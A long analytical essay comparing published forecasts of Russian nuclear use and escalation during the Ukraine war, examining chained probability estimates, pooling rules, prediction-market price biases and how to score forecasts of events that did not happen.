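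On the second step, one reader pointed out that NATO leaders had good reason to threaten a strong response even if they didn't mean it, since the threat might prevent the strike. This reader put the chance of a conventional attack at 25%, which would cut Tegmark's total to about 5%. Another reader recalled that the United States did not invade Syria after it crossed President Obama's "red line" over chemical weapons.

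One reader found the near misses reassuring, because every crisis on the list had ended without nuclear war, and thought a longer list would be even better evidence that de-escalation works. Tegmark replied that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. But the near misses provide little evidence either way about his third step, which begins after Russia has used a nuclear weapon and NATO has attacked Russian forces, because none of those crises escalated that far.

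The chain also leaves out several outcomes. Both governments might try to gain time with limited retaliation and more sanctions. Russian officers might refuse the order, the weapon might fail, or somebody might remove Putin from power between steps. Tegmark's framework can include these only as reasons to lower the existing percentages.

Readers who tried the framework with their own numbers got very different results. One used 20%, 80% and 15%, which multiply to 2.4%. Another used 10%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, about one thirty-fourth of Tegmark's figure. The two readers then argued at length with others over whether the probability of NATO's response should be 50% or 80%, until one of them noted that this changed the result by a factor of only 1.6. Changing the third step from 10% to 70% raises the result by a factor of seven.

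Tegmark gave no time span for "imminent," so nobody can convert the one in six to a monthly rate. If he meant a year, his 30% for first use comes to 2.9% a month, within the range of other October forecasts. If he meant three months, it comes to 11% a month, and he was far more worried than almost everyone else.

### How likely escalation was after first use

Several sources estimated something like the escalation step, but they defined it differently.

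| Source | Event, if first use happens | Time allowed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, October | Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | One month | 2.5% |
| Samotsvety, October | Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | One year | 9.6% |
| Swift Centre | American nuclear strike on Russia | 90 days | 11% |
| Swift Centre | US–Russia nuclear war that kills at least 1 million people | 90 days | 5% (range 0.25% to 10%) |
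| Graubard, for Samotsvety | Nuclear escalation spreads from Ukraine to NATO | Not stated | 55% (range 10% to 90%) |
| Tegmark | Conventional NATO attack, then all-out nuclear war | Not stated | 56% |

The Swift Centre's panel was more worried than Samotsvety about nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine. Its 5% is lower than Samotsvety's 9.6% for a year because it counts only conflicts that kill a million people. The panel gave an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days, which would itself count as spread beyond Ukraine. Samotsvety's two figures imply about a 4% chance of any such spread over the same period.

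Samotsvety also quoted a Metaculus community forecast that is hard to reconcile with its own. The community gave a 49% chance that nuclear weapons would hit more than two countries before 2024 if any country used one offensively by then. This condition is broader than Samotsvety's, since the first strike could have happened anywhere, but that hardly explains a fivefold difference.

Samotsvety's members disagreed with each other even more. Their forecasts for escalation within a month, which pooled to 2.5%, ranged from 0.001% to 30%. The highest was 30,000 times the lowest, compared with 270 times for first use. One member thought mutual deterrence ruled escalation out, while another thought it "not extremely unlikely" because the world would be in unprecedented territory and leaders could miscalculate.

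Similar totals can also hide differences between the steps. Graubard's 3% for nuclear escalation in Ukraine and 55% for its spread to NATO multiply to 1.65%. (Samotsvety's post gave the total as 1.3% without explanation.) Samotsvety's October forecasts for a year, 16% and 9.6%, multiply to 1.6%. The totals are almost the same, although Graubard thought first use was about five times less likely and escalation about six times more likely. The difference would matter to someone living in London if Russia used a nuclear weapon. The chance of a nuclear conflict involving NATO would then be 55% on Graubard's figures, while the chance of any spread would be under 10% on Samotsvety's.

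Logarithms can show how much of the gap between two totals comes from each step. Tegmark's total is 78 times the Swift Centre's, because his figure for first use is 7 times as high (30% against 4.3%) and his figure for escalation is 11.2 times as high (56% against 5%). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each step's share of the gap is its logarithm divided by the total:

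share due to escalation = log 11.2 ÷ log 78 = 55%

| Tegmark compared with | Total gap | Gap in first use | Gap in escalation | Share due to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre | 78 times | 7.0 times | 11.2 times | 55% |
| Samotsvety, one month per step | 127 times | 5.7 times | 22.4 times | 64% |
| Samotsvety, one year per step | 11 times | 1.9 times | 5.8 times | 74% |

Because the time span is missing, we can't tell which Samotsvety row is the fairer comparison, but the difference in escalation estimates accounts for most of the gap in both. The real disagreement over escalation is probably larger, since Tegmark's forecast covered only an all-out war, while Samotsvety's covered any nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine.

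The Swift Centre's panel also gave American strikes on Russian forces outside Russia a 51% chance, not very far from Tegmark's 80% for a conventional NATO attack. It gave a war that killed a million people a 5% chance. If such a war would always begin with those strikes, the panel's forecasts imply about a 10% chance that the strikes would lead to it. Tegmark's figure for the same stage is 70%. So he and the panel mostly agreed on how likely the West was to hit back, but disagreed about what Russia and the United States would do next.

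### What chains do to errors

Differences between forecasters grow quickly when they multiply the steps together. Scoblic and Samotsvety differed by an average factor of 2.5 at three steps, which is modest for such uncertain questions, but their final estimates were 16 times apart. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's forecasters, wrote a quick model with a range for each step. Multiplying the four low ends gives 0.3 micromorts, and multiplying the four high ends gives 900. All four values are unlikely to fall at the same end of their ranges, but a single answer such as 24 doesn't show how wide the range of possible results is.

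The differences also tend to go in the same direction from step to step, because one belief can affect several steps. Somebody who thinks leaders are reckless will give high probabilities to first use, retaliation and everything after it. A reader of Tegmark's post noted that the events themselves are linked in a similar way. If the countries involved are more inclined to escalate than they seem, every step is more likely, so treating the steps as independent makes the total probability too low.

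An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the leaders are equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Cautious leaders have a 1% chance of first use and, if that happens, a 2% chance of escalation. For reckless leaders, the chances are 9% and 40%. Multiplying the average chance of first use, 5%, by the average chance of escalation, 21%, gives about 1%. But if first use happened, there would be a 90% chance that the leaders were reckless. The chance of escalation after first use is therefore about 36%, which makes the total about 1.8%.

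First use would also have given observers some reason for comfort. One of Samotsvety's forecasters expected Russia to choose the weapon and target to avoid a nuclear response, so a strike would be most likely when Putin thought he could get away with it. A colleague was uneasy about the whole method because forecasters could model the present to some extent, but not a world in which diplomacy had already failed so badly.

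Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Yudkowsky argues that Silver imagined Trump reaching the fifth stage without imagining how strong a candidate he would have to be to get there.

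Yudkowsky also thinks that people prefer middling probabilities and that a forecaster can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing the dead would allow doctors to revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), answered that his probabilities were already conditional. He conceded that it is hard to update far enough on events one has only imagined. But he defended the method, saying that businesses use it all the time to estimate how many website visitors will buy something and that it works better than guessing the total. Those businesses can count how many people pass each stage, but nobody has counted how many nuclear strikes lead to a wider war.

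A preference for middling numbers can also push a nuclear forecast up. If the true chance of a step is one in a thousand, a forecaster who feels silly going below 5% will overstate it at least fiftyfold. The essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, in which people list many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimate each one. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 5%. If the forecaster gives each route 3%, that rises to about 14%.

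Leaving routes out has the opposite effect. The second volume of the National Academies' study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, every way of reaching the outcome. None of the chains from 2022 does so. At the end of his post, Mowshowitz named the two most likely causes of a strategic war that year. One was Putin starting it to avoid defeat by Ukraine, but Mowshowitz's chain omits this route because its first step is a conventional war between Russia and NATO.

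The Swift Centre's chain gives a 0.2% chance of a war that starts with first use and kills a million people. It leaves out wars that kill as many but start another way. The panel put the chance of such a war at less than 0.1% in any 90 days, or up to 0.2% over six months. At that upper limit, including these wars would double the total.

Samotsvety tested its own method in October by asking its forecasters directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. The pooled direct answer was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.019% from multiplying the pooled steps. Sempere had expected the multiplied figure to be higher, because the direct question covered only October, while the chain allowed up to a month for each step, so it could take three months. The chain's second step was also nuclear conflict "beyond Ukraine", while its third assumed that the conflict had reached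 NATO, which would tend to make the multiplied figure too high. Sempere thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events below 1%, and said he would trust the multiplied figure more.

The individual answers suggest a partial explanation. Assuming the published lists all give the forecasters in the same order, one forecaster's steps multiply to only 0.0026%, but their direct answer was 0.1251%. The same forecaster put the chance of a strike on London at 0.125% if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Multiplying that by the 98% chance of no use and adding the 0.0026% gives exactly 0.1251%, so nearly all the risk this forecaster saw to London came from scenarios without nuclear use in Ukraine, which the chain of steps leaves out.

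The same sum almost exactly matches the direct answers of two other forecasters, but not those of the remaining four. Two of those four gave direct answers five to nine times higher than their other forecasts imply, and the other two gave answers about 40% lower. For the whole group, the pooled omitted routes add only about 0.006 percentage points, so they cannot account for most of the gap between 0.019% and 0.066%. The rest is probably because people judge very small probabilities poorly, whether they multiply or answer directly.

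Decomposition was more useful for finding disagreements than for producing an overall estimate. The exchange between Scoblic and Samotsvety showed that they had meant different things by "escaping" and "a strike on London", which a comparison of their totals, 24 and 370 micromorts, would not have revealed. The method can also work without numbers. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that history is not a reliable guide to nuclear escalation, and suggests imagining a Russian strike and reasoning backwards to the conditions that would make it possible. Governments can then try to prevent those conditions, even if they cannot agree on how likely they are.

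## How pooling rules and market prices shape the final number

Samotsvety's estimate of a 5.3% chance of first use within a month came from a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. None of the group's seven forecasters gave that figure, and other common rules would have produced results from 4.0% to 8.2%. A prediction market also combines many opinions into one number, its price, but for unlikely events the price can be well above or below what the traders believe.

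### Seven forecasts and four pooling rules

The seven forecasts were 0.1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 27%. Taking their ordinary average, which statisticians call linear pooling, gives 8.2%. Almost half of that comes from the 27% forecast.

The median is the middle forecast, 7%. It would still be 7% if the most worried forecaster had said 90%. Using the median protects the result against wild answers, but it also discards anything that forecaster might know.

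The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pooling, multiplies instead of adding. Each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), so 27% becomes 0.37 and 0.1% becomes 0.001. For n forecasts:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The pooled odds of all seven forecasts are 0.041, a probability of 4.0%. Samotsvety used this rule but first removed the highest and lowest forecasts to limit the effect of outliers, and got 5.3%. Removing them raised the result because the lowest forecast, 0.1%, was more extreme than the highest, 27%. The odds of the lowest forecast were 1/41 of the pooled odds of all seven, while the odds of the highest were nine times the pooled odds.

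The choice of rule matters more for the later steps towards a strike on London, where the forecasters disagreed more.

| Pooling rule | First use within a month | Spread beyond Ukraine, if first use | Strike on London, if the conflict reaches NATO | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, all seven | 4.0% | 1.2% | 22% | 0.011% |
| The same without highest and lowest (published) | 5.3% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.019% |
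| Median | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0.053% |
| Ordinary average | 8.2% | 8.6% | 30% | 0.21% |

The highest of the four totals is 19 times the lowest, although all four come from the same people's answers. Under Samotsvety's March assumptions about escape and survival, a Londoner with 50 years left to live would lose about 16 hours of expected life with the published total and about a week with the ordinary average. The group advised most readers to stay but said it might be a close call, so a different formula could have changed the advice for some of them.

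The pooling rule also affects how quickly the danger seems to pass. The medians are 7% for the month and 11% for the year, so nearly two-thirds of the year's risk falls in the first month. In the published figures, the first month's share is about a third.

Samotsvety left out one forecaster when it first published 8.6%, a figure it corrected a day later. The 8.6% fits if the calculation multiplied the other four odds but still took the fifth root, which has the same effect as entering 50% for the missing forecast. That forecast was actually 7%, and omitting it would only have lowered the result to 4.9%. The same mistake reproduces the original 23% for the year. The correction reduced the apparent increase in the risk to London since March from about fivefold to less than twofold.

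### The case for each rule

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether a group pools its forecasts before or after hearing a piece of news, an attractive property called external Bayesianity. Suppose two forecasters give 1% and 20%, then both learn something that doubles their odds. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1% in either order. The ordinary average gives 19.0% if they pool first and 17.7% if they update first. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, only logarithmic pools have this property.

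There is some evidence that the rule also works in practice. When Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods in 2014 on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the ordinary average or the median. It also did slightly better on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, though giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the formula did. Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1%, so those questions provide no evidence about which rule is best when somebody forecasts 0.1%.

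The main objection to the geometric mean is that one very confident forecaster can pull it down sharply. If Samotsvety's lowest forecaster had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of all seven forecasts would have fallen from 4.0% to 2.9%, while the ordinary average would have stayed at about 8.1%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were. Giving one person this much influence is reasonable if they have strong private evidence, but not if they have overlooked something.

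The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers what to believe when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you cannot tell which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the ordinary average gives 5.5%. The average is exactly right if one expert is correct and each is equally likely to be. It also suits decisions where the expected harm is proportional to the probability, such as whether to leave London, because a small chance that the pessimist is right can account for most of the expected loss.

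The ordinary average also stays consistent when forecasters split an event into parts. Suppose one forecaster gives 9% to nuclear use in Ukraine and 1% to use elsewhere, and another gives 1% and 9%. Both put the total risk at 10%, and their average is also 10%. Logarithmic pooling of the three outcomes (Ukraine, elsewhere, no use) gives about 3% to each kind of use, for a total of about 6%.

When forecasters have different evidence, every average of their forecasts can be wrong. Imagine two forecasters who both start at 1% and then each hear a different, independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by five. Each now says 4.8%, so any average is also 4.8%, but someone who had heard both pieces would say 20%. To correct for this kind of excessive caution, some researchers "extremize" a pooled forecast, pushing it away from 50%. In this example, that would lower the forecast when it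 should rise. Extremizing would also have greatly changed Samotsvety's forecast. Raising the pooled odds of all seven forecasters to the power of 1.5, for instance, turns 4.0% into 0.8%.

Samotsvety's forecasters mostly read the same news, so careless answers were probably a bigger problem than missing private evidence. A reader who checked whether each forecaster's answers were consistent with one another thought only three of the seven had given no implausible numbers. Two of the others, for example, had put less than a tenth of the year's escalation risk in the first month after a nuclear strike. A member replied that the group had worked quickly, like an emergency response team, and that trimming had filtered out the worst answers. Another member defended outliers in general, having once given a tied national election a 10% to 20% chance when the crowd's estimate was near zero.

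If the published lists keep the forecasters in the same order, the three consistent forecasters gave 27%, 4% and 7% for first use, which pool to 9.5% using the geometric mean of odds. For escalation they gave 15%, 9% and 5%, which pool to 8.9%, compared with the published 2.5%. Three people are too few to rely on, but the choice of forecasters affected the escalation estimate about as much as the choice of formula.

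### Platforms that do not accept less than 1%

Because of the 1% minimum, four of the eight questions in Metaculus's March project had the same median of at most 1%. They covered a nuclear detonation in Ukraine, a Russian one in the United States, a Russian one in another NATO country, and offensive use of a nuclear weapon by the United States. These events were surely not equally likely, but readers can't rank them from the published figures.

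We can estimate what the forecasters really thought about one of the four, a warhead detonating in the United States. They gave full-scale war a 0.35% chance and generally thought it was about half as likely as such a detonation, which implies about 0.7% for the detonation.

A minimum allowed forecast distorts the median fairly little, since a median of 1% just means that at least half the group entered 1%, but it can distort the geometric mean badly. If Samotsvety's forecasters had used a platform with a 1% minimum, their geometric mean for first use would have risen from 4.0% to 5.4%. For escalation, where two of the forecasters were below 1%, it would have risen from 1.2% to 4.4%.

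The distortion grows as the deadline approaches. A forecaster who entered 1% in the last week of December 2022 was nominally forecasting a weekly risk equivalent to 41% a year, even if they thought the chance was close to zero.

### What a price says about traders' beliefs

On 19 October 2022, *Crypto Predictions Site Polymarket Taking Bets* (Wang, 2022) reported a 6% market probability of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. A dollar on "Yes" would return about $17 if Russia used a nuclear weapon, and a dollar on "No" would return $1.06 if it did not. Someone who thought the chance was 10% could expect to profit from "Yes", and someone who thought it was 2% from "No".

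The market price settles where the two sides balance, which may not be at the traders' average belief. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) describe a model by Charles Manski in which everyone bets their entire wealth on the side they prefer. Each "Yes" contract needs a matching "No", so at a price of 6 cents, 6% of the money must be on "Yes" and 94% on "No". If all traders are equally rich, we can infer from the price only that 6% of them think the chance is above 6% and the rest think it is lower.

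Their average belief could then be anywhere from 0.4%, if the "Yes" side is barely above 6% and everyone else is at zero, to 11.6%, if the "Yes" side is certain and everyone else is just below 6%. Few people bet everything they own, so the range would be narrower in practice. In other models, where traders bet more cautiously and their beliefs are spread evenly around the average, the price equals the average belief.

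### Why 2 cents may mean 1%

Correcting a price that is slightly too high takes money and time. Selling a "Yes" contract at 2 cents ties up 98 cents until the market closes, because the seller must be able to pay out a dollar. If a safe investment elsewhere pays interest, the sale is worthwhile only if the chance of the event is below:

break-even chance = 1 − (1 − price) × (1 + interest)

At 4% a year, interest over three months is about 1%. A trader who sells at 2 cents then breaks even if the true chance is 1 − 0.98 × 1.01, or 1.0%. A trader who thinks the chance is 1% has no reason to sell, so the price can stay at 2 cents even if everyone agrees it is too high.

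Interest explains much less of a 6-cent price, for which the break-even chance is 5.1%. For that price to fit a true chance of 1%, traders would need to earn about 5.3% in three months elsewhere, or 23% a year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on AI timelines that considers nuclear war as a possible delay, notes more generally that interest of 5% a year can shift market probabilities by about 5%.

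Moving money in and out of Polymarket could cost more than waiting. The site used a digital currency tied to the dollar, and one reader of Samotsvety's post worried about paying 2% to convert money in each direction. With those fees and interest, that reader would break even on a 6-cent sale if the chance of nuclear use was about 1.2%. Conversion fees could have kept newcomers from correcting the price, but another reader said that some exchanges converted money for free, and traders who already had money on Polymarket did not need to convert any.

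Fees can also affect prices on some platforms. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants* shows that a fee on winnings can separate the price from the true probability even in a model where they would otherwise be equal, while a trading fee that costs both sides the same amount does not. Fees were probably a minor issue for the nuclear contracts, since Struct, a site with data on Polymarket, lists none for the follow-up contract, which ran to June 2023.

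Thin trading was a bigger problem. The follow-up contract had only 70 traders and 245 transactions, according to Struct. The 2022 contract was busier, with $156,000 of trades by 26 October, but a few determined people could still have moved the price. Wang also notes that Polymarket had excluded Americans after a $1.4 million fine from a US regulator, which kept out many people who might have had useful information.

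Traders also had to guess how Polymarket would settle an unclear case. Its rules required an offensive detonation that Russia had claimed or that was "widely accepted" to be Russian. People might reasonably dispute whether a blast over the Black Sea that killed nobody, or one that Russia denied, met those rules. Such uncertainty tends to raise low prices. If the true chance is 1% and the market has a 1% risk of settling the wrong way, "Yes" pays out about 2% of the time.

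A contract on a wider nuclear war has the opposite problem, because the winners might be dead or have nothing to spend their money on. Suppose the chance of such a war is 10%, and a dollar afterwards would be worth a tenth as much to traders as a dollar now. They would value a contract that pays $1 at only about 1 cent. This distortion was probably small for first nuclear use in Ukraine, since most forecasters expected such a strike to stay limited.

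The 6-cent price looks high beside other forecasts from the same time. Assuming constant risk over time, the Swift Centre's late-October forecast of 4% by the end of April implies about 1.5% by the end of December. Polymarket was at 6 cents both at the start of October and on the 26th, although more than a quarter of the time until the end of December had passed between those dates. Traders may have been reacting to Shoigu's "dirty bomb" calls three days earlier, but the price had been the same before the calls.

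### How accurate are cheap contracts?

Gamblers have long overpaid for bets on unlikely winners, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. They may enjoy a small chance of a large prize or overestimate small probabilities. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races that found this pattern, and warns that a market can be accurate overall but still badly calibrated for unlikely events.

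The bias is large on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Bürgi and colleagues studied more than 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The busiest markets showed the bias too. All the prices come from the last ten days before a market closed, so forgone interest can hardly explain losses this large.

Results for Polymarket are less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and found that buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 6% when each question had equal weight, but gained 4% when each event, which may include many related questions, had equal weight. The second result is weak evidence about wars, because two-thirds of the events concerned cryptocurrencies. In politics, buyers lost under both main methods.

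To see what this could mean for the nuclear contract, we can reduce its 6-cent price by the average loss in each dataset.

| Contracts under 10 cents | Average return to buyers | Chance implied by a 6-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all subjects | Loss of over 60% | Less than about 2.4% |
| Polymarket politics, weighted by money spent | Loss of 46% | 3.2% |
| Polymarket politics, each question equal | Loss of 16% | 5.0% |
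| Polymarket, all subjects, each question equal | Loss of 6% | 5.6% |
| Polymarket, all subjects, each event equal | Gain of 4% | 6.2% |

The first row probably overcorrects, since Kalshi's losses were worst for the cheapest contracts and the figure includes some fees. The political rows are a better guide and suggest that the price overstated the chance by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.9. But they come mostly from questions about ordinary politics in later years. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trades, so the correction may not apply to nuclear war.

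Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested some of the usual explanations for the bias, including fees and the cash that sellers must tie up. Buyers of cheap contracts lost money even in markets without reported fees, and they lost no less in markets where sellers could tie up less cash. Fees and tied-up cash may still have affected a contract that ran for months, but they do not seem to be the main reason for the bias.

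### Nuclear risk in the stock market

Stock markets are far larger than prediction markets, but getting a nuclear probability out of them is even harder. In March 2022 the economist Willem Buiter (2022) saw no meaningful fall in Western share or bond prices and thought investors were underestimating the danger. In another article, he discussed the investment strategist Peter Berezin, who put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% and still advised people to stay "bullish on stocks".

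Berezin's advice is less absurd than it sounds, because selling shares for cash gives no protection against a war that would make shares, bonds and cash all worthless. Investors may as well choose whatever does best if there is no war, so share prices could stay high even if everyone believed the 10%. Buiter accepted that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, but in the Daily Maverick version he objected that shares would still be a bad purchase if they were already overpriced.

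Comparing companies with one another avoids part of this problem, because a limited war would hurt some more than others. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximity to War* that companies nearer Ukraine had lower share returns in the four weeks around the invasion. The difference was 1.1 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres, after allowing for trade links. Investors evidently took the risk of a wider war seriously, but most ways a war could spread are not nuclear. Tong (2022), in *The Repercussions of War Risks*, found considerable falls in asset prices across 87 economies on days of intense war news, but he also did not separate nuclear risk from other risks.

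Finer's (2022) study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, *No Shock Waves through Wall Street*, comes closer to isolating the nuclear danger. It found that companies headquartered in likely target areas had lower returns. The whole market's reaction was harder to interpret. Investors may have underreacted to the danger or been unusually willing to bear risk, or surveys from the time may not accurately reflect what they believed. Each explanation implies a different probability of nuclear war for the same share prices.

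## What the absence of nuclear use does and does not show

By early December 2026, almost five years into the war, Russia had not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. This favours the low forecasts over the high ones, but only slightly, because even most of the worried forecasters had put the chance of first use below 50%.

### Scoring forecasts of an event that did not happen

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

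Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If no nuclear weapon is used, a 30% forecast scores 0.09, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 0% forecast scores 0. When an event does not happen, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, even if the forecaster gave the question no thought.

The likelihood ratio is a better guide to how far the outcome should change our trust in two forecasters. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of nuclear use, as Tegmark did, and another gave 5% for the same event and period. They gave 70% and 95% to no use, so the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. If we trusted them equally beforehand, the odds in favour of the first forecaster fall from 1:1 to 0.74:1, which leaves the first with 42% of our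 trust and the second with 58%. We would have learned much more from a nuclear strike, because the ratio would have been 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6, and the first forecaster would have had 86% of our trust.

The same calculation works for the seven forecasts of first use within a year that Samotsvety published in October 2022. Someone who trusted all seven equally would have given each a starting weight of 14.3%.

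| Forecast of first use within a year | Brier score | Probability given to no use | Trust after a year without use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 99.5% | 17.6% |
| 11% (three forecasters) | 0.012 | 89% | 15.7% each |
| 20% | 0.040 | 80% | 14.1% |
| 38% | 0.144 | 62% | 10.9% |
| 42% | 0.176 | 58% | 10.2% |

The worst Brier score is about 7,000 times the best, but the forecaster with the worst score still gets more than half as much trust as the one with the best. Weighting the forecasts by these new levels of trust lowers their average only from 19.1% to 16.6%.

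A longer record without nuclear use helps to distinguish between estimates of the risk, but only slowly. If one person thinks the yearly risk is 1% and another thinks it is 10%, a year without nuclear use is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, times as likely on the first view. It takes about 31 such years (log 20 ÷ log 1.1) for the evidence to favour the first view by 20 to 1. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% to the same standard takes about 331 years. The war so far favours 1% over 10% by about 1.6 to 1, and the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki favour 0.1% over 1% by only about 2 to 1. These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year.

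### Is scoring useless?

Mowshowitz called scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless here". He wrote that people could look back and judge whether their reasoning had been good, but that saying "I was right" would be meaningless.

He is right about the forecasts he was discussing. It would take more than 700 years without nuclear use for the evidence to favour Samotsvety's monthly estimate of 24 micromorts over Scoblic's 370 by 20 to 1. Bets have the same weakness, since someone who bets against an event with a 5% chance wins 19 times in 20.

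But his claim does not hold for forecasts that are high or often repeated. If we had initially trusted two forecasters equally, and one had given first use a 90% chance while the other said 5%, the first would now have less than 10% of our trust. If a forecaster had said 7% every month since October 2022, the 50 months without nuclear use would favour a rival who said 1% a month by about 23 to 1. A few years of scoring could therefore identify someone who persistently and greatly overestimates the risk, but it could not show whether a cautious forecaster should have said 1% or 0.1%.

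In their April 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton explain that forecasters could calibrate themselves on nuclear use only if they had many nuclear strikes and near misses to learn from.

The study also tested what forecasting can offer without calibration. In 2024, 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts attended workshops on hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths. Participants estimated how likely the crisis was to pass further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

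Participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war in one China scenario differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, war would be expected after 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Kwong and her colleagues attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about escalation rather than to faults in forecasting as a method. This explanation is only partly convincing. If two people differ a hundredfold at each of five steps, their overall estimates differ by ten orders of magnitude. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities, and none heard the others' numbers before submitting their own. Kwong and her colleagues also say that the differences between the very smallest estimates probably mean nothing.

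The exercise's best results do not depend on anyone's probability being accurate. Participants said escalation was hard to predict, but on average they each gave a 70% to 75% probability to a single favourite route to all-out war. As a group, they had five to eight different favourites for each scenario, so many of them must have been overconfident. The exercise also drew attention to early nuclear alerts. Participants estimated that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then.

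The practical gains were smaller. Participants proposed much the same safety measures as they probably would have without the exercise, and they often struggled to suggest any for the steps that were most important according to their own estimates. Kwong and her colleagues recommend that forecasters round nuclear probabilities to one significant figure and publish the range of individual forecasts. By that standard, Samotsvety should have reported its 5.3% as "5%, with individual forecasts from 0.1% to 27%".

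The study cites evidence that the difference between 10% and 1% is usually meaningful when skilled geopolitical forecasters give those estimates. A good record on ordinary questions therefore still supports a forecaster's estimate of 10% for a single step, but it gives much less support to an estimate of one in 100,000 reached by multiplying the probabilities of five steps.

### Related forecasts that did resolve

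The Swift Centre's panel made many forecasts in 2022 that we can now check. In *Russian invasion of Ukraine*, it gave a 21% chance of a full ceasefire before 2023. No ceasefire occurred, so the forecast's Brier score was a respectable 0.04.

The panel did worse on the fighting. In October, according to UnHerd, it gave Ukraine chances ranging from 21% to 71% of taking each of four cities by April 2023, and Ukraine took none of them. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A stalled offensive explains all four outcomes, so they were not four separate mistakes. The panel's figures were also consistent with a chance of up to 29% that Ukraine would take none of the cities.

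The panel's nuclear forecast of 9% may have been too high because the panel expected too many Russian defeats, even if it was right about how Putin would respond to them.

Very few of the conditional forecasts about nuclear use became testable. The closest was the panel's forecast that, if Russia lost all of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces, there would be a 3.2% chance of a nuclear detonation in the following month. Russia lost Kherson city and the land west of the Dnipro, but kept the rest of Kherson province.

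Some forecasts were conditional on Russia not using a nuclear weapon, and that condition was met. In that case, Samotsvety gave a 0.13% chance of nuclear conflict outside Ukraine within a year. The Swift Centre gave 0.6% to a NATO country's forces entering Ukraine in any 90 days, and 4.2% to Putin leaving office. None of these events happened in the periods covered, but the probabilities were so low that this hardly tests the forecasts. The panel also gave a 26% chance of war across the Taiwan Strait within five years if there was no detonation in Europe, a period that runs until late 2027.

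### Forecasts that change over time

Some forecasting errors can also be detected before a question resolves. Someone who says 5% today but expects to say 10% next week already has a reason to say 10%. A good forecast should equal the average of the forecasts its maker might make later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecast with a deadline normally falls as time passes without the event, but its expected future value should still equal its current value. At a constant monthly risk, the Swift Centre's 9% forecast should have fallen to about 8.1% after three weeks without a detonation. At the start of those weeks, there was about a 1% chance of a detonation, which would have raised the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average about 9% (99% × 8.1% + 1% × 100%).

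The panel's forecast actually fell to 4.3%. The extra fall was justified only if the news of those weeks was about twice as likely if no strike was coming as if one was. Some of that news was relevant, especially Putin's statement that there was "no point" in using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. But one forecaster cited Russia's mobilisation, which had begun before the first forecast, so the panel may have been slow to take it into account.

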